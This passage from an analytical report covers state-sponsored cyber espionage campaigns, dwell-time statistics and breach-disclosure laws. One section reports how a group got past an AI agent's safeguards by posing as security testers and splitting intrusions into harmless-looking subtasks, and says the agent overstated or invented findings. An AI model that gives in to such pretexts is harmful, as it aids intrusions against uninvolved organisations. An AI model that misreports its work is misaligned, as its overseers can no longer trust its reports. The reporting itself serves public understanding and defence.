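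Police and intelligence agencies have interrupted several of these networks. In January 2024 American officials announced that the FBI had removed malware from hundreds of American routers used by Volt Typhoon, the group they link to China. The following month they announced a similar operation against a network of routers that criminals had infected and Russia's GRU had then taken over. In September 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 devices, which it said the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group controlled.

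None of these operations is known to have stopped an intrusion in the table, and their effects can be temporary. In the Volt Typhoon case, restarting a router undid the FBI's protection against reinfection, and many of the routers were too old to get a permanent fix.

### Does the pattern match the 2026 figures?

In the table, deception is more than twice as common as exploiting a flaw. Mandiant found nearly the reverse among its 2025 cases where the way in was known. Exploits accounted for 32% of those cases, and voice and email phishing together for 17%.

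Part of the difference comes from Mandiant's sample, which consists of organisations whose intrusions it investigated, most often in technology, finance, business services and healthcare. A volunteer who maintains a free package usually can't hire an incident-response firm, and a scholar whose personal email account is hacked probably won't. Most of the attackers also weren't known spies. Of the threat clusters Mandiant observed, 41% were after money and 16% were engaged in espionage, up from 8% the year before. The published summary doesn't cover how the espionage groups got in.

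The table is biased toward deception, because security firms that scan email can readily find and report lures, whereas an exploit against an old network device may leave no surviving record. If all five unknown cases began with an exploit, the table would have nine exploits and ten deceptions. The safest reading is that institutions with many servers need to worry at least as much about exposed systems as about phishing, while maintainers and policy experts mostly face deception.

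These cases also differ from Mandiant's investigations in how the intrusions were discovered. Outsiders exposed at least ten of the 23 cases, but they were the first to alert the victim in only 34% of Mandiant's investigations. In another 14%, the attackers announced themselves, which spies, unlike extortionists, have no reason to do.

### How do state groups use AI?

#### The Claude Code campaign

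In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese state-sponsored and names it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

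The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Their system used Claude to split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a server or trying a password, and gave these to other instances of Claude. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network. A person then spent two to ten minutes checking the findings and approving the attack.

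Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to keep. The estimate is based on the number and pattern of requests, so it measures how much Claude did rather than how important its work was. A person's ten-minute decision to attack a government agency may matter more than hours of scanning by Claude.

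Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time that automation had saved. Most of the tools Claude used were ordinary open-source security programs.

The *Express Tribune* pointed out that Anthropic had not released the technical data others would need to fully confirm its account. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told *Ars Technica* that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious research to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands of requests, often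 several per second.

The lack of data matters more for some claims than for others. Anthropic could see the group's requests to Claude, so it was well placed to describe them and Claude's replies. It also reported mistakes that make the campaign look less impressive. But it gave no evidence for its claim that the Chinese state sponsored the group, so outsiders have to take that on trust.

#### Other groups in 2026

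Anthropic's 2026 report links the Russian group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks to Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If any did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from one organisation, then spent several days working out the system's design and suppliers.

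The same report describes an espionage operation in which Chinese-speaking people, probably in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of the group were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. This was the group whose automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. It's unclear whether they worked for the state. They collected foreign military and policy documents, but Anthropic says their hands-on work concentrated on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence operation.

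Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This has little bearing on the argument that a state was behind the XZ Utils backdoor, since that operation ended in early 2024, but it weakens similar arguments about new attacks.

Malware can also use a language model while it runs. Lee and colleagues cite the Russia-aligned program LAMEHUG as an example. But Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, because most successful intrusions Mandiant saw still came from human and organisational failures.

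#### New methods or only more speed?

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. On 24 November 2026, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

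The FBI has similar evidence on ARTEX, a tool that takes a goal in ordinary language and uses an outside AI model to plan and carry out the attack. The FBI matched its actions to techniques already in MITRE's catalogue, such as exploiting exposed applications and reusing stolen passwords, but some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining powerful access in under three hours. Both criminals and state groups have used ARTEX, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

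Attacks automated with AI are often easy to notice because they generate so much traffic. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), whose title uses the American government's current term for AI, lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered logins as typical signs. Being noticed is a bigger problem for a spy who wants to stay for a year than for a criminal who may need only an afternoon to steal data. The NCSC warned that future tools may be harder to notice, so its reassuring findings may not apply to the most careful state groups.

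AI can also find flaws that nobody knew about, which makes it harder to separate speeding up old methods from creating new ones. Exploiting an unknown flaw is an old method, but it used to require scarce experts. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described new test results as "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the network had no deliberately planted flaw. Nobody was defending it, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have avoided setting off an alert like Cloudflare's, or finished before anyone responded to it.

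## How deep does the access go, and how much do public reports miss?

The depth of a spying campaign can be measured in at least three ways: how many organisations the intruders entered, how long they stayed, and how much they could control. A campaign may be deep by only some of these measures. In 2023, Chinese hackers could have opened almost any mailbox in Microsoft's email service, but investigators counted only 503 people whose email the hackers had opened.

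Counts of organisations also differ because sources may count those that intruders *targeted* (showed an interest in), *entered* (gained access to their systems), or *robbed* (copied something from). Kutscher reports that Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. In the other 60%, the intruders may have taken nothing or taken data without leaving evidence.

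### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese group that spied on phone and internet companies. Its campaign began in 2019, but investigators didn't discover it until 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Those five years cover the whole campaign, not the group's time inside any one company.

In August 2025 the FBI's Brett Leatherman gave interviews that produced two different totals for Salt Typhoon. *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (Defense One, 2025) reports that the FBI had told at least 600 organisations that the group was interested in their systems. *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies* (Whittaker, 2025) counts the American companies the group had broken into. The articles also differ on the figure of about 80 countries, which Defense One describes as targeted and Whittaker as hacked. No later official total seems to have replaced these, although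 an FBI official said in February 2026 that the group was still a broad threat, according to CyberScoop.

The hackers intercepted more than a million call records, Fortune reported. A call record shows who phoned whom and when, but not what they said. The hackers also targeted the calls and texts of a little over 100 Americans, including Donald Trump. They also reached a system that handles court-approved wiretaps, which could have shown China whom the United States was watching.

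The number of known victims has depended on how thoroughly people searched. By early December 2024, American officials knew of eight telecoms companies that the group had entered. They found a ninth after telling companies how to search their networks, Fortune (2024) reported.

The group also targeted universities. In February 2025, the security firm Recorded Future reported that the group had tried to exploit more than 1,000 Cisco network devices in about two months, including some at UCLA and Delft University of Technology. The firm thought the group might be after telecommunications and engineering research, but did not report that any had been stolen.

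Two disclosures in 2026 added to public knowledge of the background, but not to the count of victims. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the phone networks were "perilous". The government withheld the report containing the warning, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

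The other disclosure came from a congressional investigation. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three state-owned Chinese companies still had equipment and network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who dismissed the claims as having no factual basis. The experts have a point about the routes, since internet traffic crosses the networks of many companies that have no part in its purpose.

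### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, which American officials also link to China, has mostly broken into companies that run essential services. CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, published with allied agencies in 2024, reports that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The American agencies were highly confident that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denies involvement.

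Much of the agencies' case rests on how little the group did after it got in, took passwords and studied the network. A spy would normally go on to copy documents. At one victim, the group probably copied the central database of user accounts repeatedly from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords current. The agencies confirmed one case in which the group had reached a control system, a computer that runs physical equipment, and was in a position to reach a second.

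That pattern may have changed. Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, found the group stealing sensor and operational data in 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Such data could help plan sabotage, but it might also be useful for ordinary industrial espionage.

The latest count comes from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the lab has notified hundreds of victims, including universities, defence contractors and water companies. Volt Typhoon reached them through chains of hijacked routers and other devices, and could build a new chain in under two minutes. Some of these devices belonged to organisations rather than households, so a notified university could have been a target or only a route to one.

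Black Lotus Labs warned against treating its figure as a complete count. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities. Two months earlier, American authorities had disrupted a China-backed operation whose victims included the same department, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). The shared victim isn't enough to show that the two were the same campaign.

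### BRICKSTORM

Of the three campaigns, BRICKSTORM matters most for source code. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions at American law firms, technology companies and suppliers of online software and business services. In several cases the intruders used genuine passwords to log in to a company's internal code store and downloaded whole repositories. They also read the email of developers, system administrators and people whose work related to China's economic or intelligence interests.

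The intruders hid the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. From there they often moved to the servers that run an organisation's virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Someone who controls such a server can copy any machine on it. In at least two cases the intruders cloned machines that held passwords for much of the organisation. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never ran. In a log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruders made a clone and deleted it within half an hour.

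The intruders stayed for 393 days on average. Many victims' logs no longer went back far enough to show how the intruders got in. At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to wait months before making contact. The company could easily have declared the intrusion over in that time.

There is no full public count of the victims. Some were suppliers, so a list of the companies broken into would also leave out some organisations that lost data. Kutscher describes how a group that Mandiant suspects is part of the same cluster moved from an online software provider into an American legal organisation and a government body, looking for files on national security and trade.

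### The Microsoft signing key

When someone logs in to an online service, the service gives their browser a token, a small file that confirms who they are. The service signs each token with a secret key, and its mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. A thief with the key can forge tokens for other people without knowing their passwords.

In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for organisations' accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and outside experts, counted 22 organisations and 503 individuals as victims, including the US commerce secretary, according to The Record. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to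 some mailboxes for at least six weeks, according to Fortune (2024). Three think tanks and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre were also among the victims.

The campaign was short and had few victims, but the board concluded that the key and the flaw together could have opened essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's online email service. The hackers probably chose their victims carefully because each extra mailbox made discovery more likely.

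The State Department caught the intruders because it noticed unusual access in its logs. Mammoth Times reports that the department was paying for a higher tier of Microsoft's service. Customers on cheaper plans couldn't see the same records, so a victim with less money might have had no way of noticing the intrusion. Microsoft later gave more customers access to these logs.

Nobody has publicly established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft said in September 2023 that it had probably leaked in a crash report, a file that records what a program was doing when it failed. The board found that Microsoft had no proof of this and criticised the company for leaving the statement uncorrected for months. Few other investigations have produced such a detailed independent account of a company's failures. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, before they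 could finish reviewing Salt Typhoon.

### The SharePoint attacks

SharePoint is Microsoft software that organisations use to store and share documents. In July 2025 attackers exploited a zero-day in the version that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third China-based group that also used ransomware. Kutscher counts at least two clusters that exploited the flaw before there was a fix and three more afterwards.

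The Dutch security firm Eye Security, which discovered the attacks, put the number of victims at about 400 within a week. It got this figure by scanning the internet for traces the attackers had left on servers. Vaisha Bernard, one of its researchers, told Reuters there were many more, because some attack methods left no traces a scan could find.

Headlines focused on one victim, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons. Its parent, the Energy Department, said the attack had affected a very small number of systems, and Bloomberg's source knew of no theft of sensitive or classified information. The agency's importance is little evidence of how far the attackers got. The department had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, but public document servers are normally well separated from classified networks.

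Installing Microsoft's fix was not enough to remove attackers, because many had copied cryptographic keys from the servers and could get back in until the owners replaced the keys. Kutscher reports that most of the activity Mandiant saw after the break-ins was reconnaissance and preparation for a longer stay. Attackers may therefore have broken into some victims' servers in July 2025 and stolen data much later, if at all.

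| Campaign | Number of organisations | What the intruders took | Time | Greatest known control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon | About 600 warned; at least 200 American companies entered | Over a million call records | Five years before discovery, for the whole campaign | Phone networks and a wiretap system |
| Volt Typhoon | Hundreds notified as victims | Passwords; some operational data | At least five years at some victims | One industrial control system |
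| BRICKSTORM | No full count | Email, source code, passwords | 393 days on average | Servers that run other machines |
| Microsoft signing key | 22 entered | About 60,000 emails from one victim | At least six weeks | Potentially almost any mailbox |
| SharePoint | About 400 entered, by one count | Server keys; otherwise mostly unknown | Varied by victim | Document servers |

### What i-Soon's own files showed

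The figures above come from victims, investigators and officials. The files leaked from the contractor i-Soon in February 2024 are valuable because they come from an attacker and include intrusions whether or not the victim noticed.

SentinelOne's analysts concluded from the files that i-Soon had compromised at least 14 governments, as well as universities, NATO and pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong. *The Washington Post* found a spreadsheet of 80 foreign targets that the company appeared to have breached. The spreadsheet listed 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and three terabytes of call logs from the South Korean phone company LG U Plus. i-Soon's clients were mainly local and provincial offices of China's police and Ministry of State Security, along with the military.

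i-Soon's prices were surprisingly low. One client paid about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, according to *The New York Times*. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. They said the company's price was $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into, and that it sometimes broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer among at least 43 government offices.

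If that is right, asking what a government would want with a particular victim can mislead investigators. A contractor may steal from a university because its systems are easy to break into and someone might pay for what they contain.

i-Soon's sales documents were meant to impress customers, so the company may have exaggerated its access or presented old data as new. A sample of stolen data shows that i-Soon had the data, but not that it stole the data or still had access. i-Soon had roughly 100 employees and was one of many competing contractors, so its files can't provide a total for China, let alone for other countries.

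### Why dwell times mislead

Suppose spies break into 100 laboratories on the same day (the figures are invented). Forty of the laboratories each catch a careless spy after 20 days, but nobody notices the careful spies in the other 60. A security firm that investigates every discovered case will report a median dwell time of 20 days, whether there are no careful spies or 6,000.

A little over two years later, a new scanner exposes 30 of the careful spies, each of whom has been inside for 800 days. In the same year the laboratories catch another 40 careless newcomers, again after 20 days each. The firm now has 70 cases. The median is still 20 days, because more than half of the cases are short, but the average has risen from 20 days to 354. The average rose because the laboratories got better at finding spies, though a reader might conclude that security had collapsed. Neither figure includes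 the 30 careful spies who are still inside.

Published figures for how long intruders went undetected are hard to compare. Mandiant's figures for 2025, 14 days for all cases and 122 for espionage, are medians, whereas the 393 days for BRICKSTORM is an average. A few very long intrusions can raise an average a great deal, so comparing it with the medians exaggerates the difference. Mandiant also released a BRICKSTORM scanner, which made more old intrusions likely to come to light. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, predicted in September 2025 that many organisations would find current or past compromises, CyberScoop reported.

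Kutscher's long-term figures show that the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025, and that the share of intrusions lasting more than a year fell from 19% in 2018 to 6% in 2025. Some of this is probably real progress, since companies have bought much better monitoring. But ransomware gangs became far more common over the same period, and they reveal themselves when they demand money. In 2025, the median was seven days in cases where the attackers told the victim. More such cases lower the overall median even if the detection of spies doesn't improve.

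Only 0.2% of Mandiant's 2025 cases had lasted five years or more. The true share of such intrusions may be higher, because investigators are least likely to find the spies who can stay that long.

Missing logs can make an intrusion look smaller or larger than it was. If the oldest surviving trace of an intruder is 90 days old, investigators may record a dwell time of 90 days for a stay of two years. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that a victim that can't tell what an intruder copied may have to assume the worst and report all the data the intruder could have copied. The Australian National University did this when it first reported 19 years of records as affected.

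### Who looks, and what they gain from it

Organisations with money and skilled staff find more intruders, so they are likely to be over-represented among known victims. Dragos' chief executive, Rob Lee, told reporters that some sites Volt Typhoon has compromised are ones "we will never find". He thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the group, but many water utilities would never be able to. No one can check his claim about undiscovered intrusions, and Dragos sells the kind of monitoring these utilities lack. Still, his reasoning is sound, since a utility without security staff is unlikely to notice an intruder who uses genuine passwords and no malware. Much the same applies to a university department that runs its own servers.

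Security firms also choose what to publish. A report on new malware or a named state group attracts more journalists and customers than a report on another break-in through an old password. Firms therefore have a reason to favour unusual campaigns over ordinary ones and to stress how dangerous their discoveries are. But inventing intrusions would be a serious risk, because competitors often examine the same malware.

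Security firms rarely name their customers, so two firms may describe the same victim without outsiders knowing. Adding their totals could therefore count some victims twice, and the public figures may still leave out most intrusions by careful attackers.

Lumen has a further interest because it sells internet connections and security services, and press reports named it among Salt Typhoon's victims. A large part of the internet's traffic crosses its network, so it can also observe traffic that most security firms never see. Its commercial interest and its unusually good evidence both come from running that network, so readers can't simply separate the two.

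### Spying by Western states

Public reports on American and British operations are scarce, and many of the best ones depend on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported from those documents that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had broken into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, by sending engineers to fake LinkedIn pages that infected their computers. GCHQ wanted to reach equipment that handles calls by people travelling abroad. The operation closely resembled Salt Typhoon, although the reported number of victims was much smaller.

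Many large security firms are based in the countries concerned and sell to their governments. The malware at Belgacom belonged to a family called Regin, which Symantec first described publicly in November 2014 without naming a country. Ronald Prins, whose Dutch firm Fox-IT had helped Belgacom remove the malware, told Mashable he had kept quiet because he didn't want to interfere with American and British operations. His admission is rare direct evidence that a security firm withheld a discovery for political reasons.

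Russian and Chinese firms have the opposite incentive and have filled part of the gap. Kaspersky published its own detailed study of Regin and identified Jean-Jacques Quisquater, a Belgian professor of cryptography, as one victim. Chinese agencies have accused the NSA of breaking into a university and a national time centre, but have published little that outsiders could test.

A count of public reports by country mainly measures who investigates whom. The lack of reports about Western agencies therefore doesn't show whether they spy on foreign researchers and software companies as much as China does or only rarely.

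### What victims have to report

Laws requiring victims to report intrusions could correct some of these biases. However, most existing reporting requirements are meant to protect investors, patients or the public from a particular harm, and were not designed to reveal espionage.

| Victim | What it must report | Who is told | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company listed in the United States | An incident that matters to investors | The public | Four working days after deciding that it matters |
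| American hospital or medical school | A breach of unprotected health records | Patients and the health department | 60 days after discovery |
| American university with certain defence contracts | An incident affecting protected defence information | The Defense Department | 72 hours |
| University in the European Union | A personal-data breach that puts people at risk | The regulator, and the people concerned if the risk is high | 72 hours for the regulator |
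| Leading AI developer, under California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's emergency office | 15 days |
| Leading AI developer, under New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | A state office | 72 hours |

#### Listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the four-day rule in 2023 and tells companies not to delay unreasonably in deciding whether an incident matters. F5 delayed publication for about a month under the national-security exception, which lets the attorney general postpone it by 30 days, then by another 30, and in extraordinary cases by 60 more. The commission can allow longer delays.

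Whether a theft matters to investors depends partly on the size of the company. Stolen source code might be a disaster for a small software firm but make no visible difference to the profits of Google or Microsoft. The larger company may therefore be free to stay silent about a theft that the smaller one would have to announce, even though many more people use the larger company's products.

#### Universities

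American universities have no general duty to tell the public that someone has stolen their research. State laws require them to notify people whose personal data leaks, and medical schools must also report the loss of patient records. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's notice about its REDCap system, for example, dealt with personal information. If someone stole three years of unpublished measurements from a physics department, but no personal data, the department might have to tell only a funder.

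This partly explains why the public knows more about stolen student and patient records than about stolen research. That difference doesn't show that spies prefer records.

#### AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a state copied a model and quietly used it for research, the theft would probably not be reportable. The rest of the definition covers catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer in dangerous ways.

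Reports under SB 53 go to officials and are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary, but it must combine the details and remove the developers' names.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed required reporting a theft of weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. The state later rewrote the act to resemble California's, and the final definition appears to require death or injury, as California's does. New York's shorter deadline therefore makes little difference to a theft that harms nobody at first.

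Keeping such reports confidential can be reasonable, because a public announcement could reveal to the thieves what investigators know, invite others to try the same route, and discourage companies from looking too closely for intruders. These are reasons to delay publication or leave out details, but not to exempt developers from telling the government in confidence that a foreign state has copied their models.

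#### Thefts that can stay secret

Under these rules, American victims may never have to tell the public about several kinds of theft:

- A private software company loses its source code, but no personal data.
- A university loses unpublished research that contains no personal or medical records.
- A private AI developer loses model weights, and nobody is known to have died or been injured as a result.
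- A listed company loses code, research or weights, and reasonably decides that the loss doesn't matter to investors.

Contracts may require a victim to warn customers or funders, but the victim can usually ask them to keep the warning confidential. Some victims disclose the intrusion publicly anyway, as Cloudflare did.

A listed company whose main product is an AI model would find it hard to argue that losing the model's weights didn't matter to investors. Anthropic has been in that position since its shares began trading in late 2026, while OpenAI is still private.
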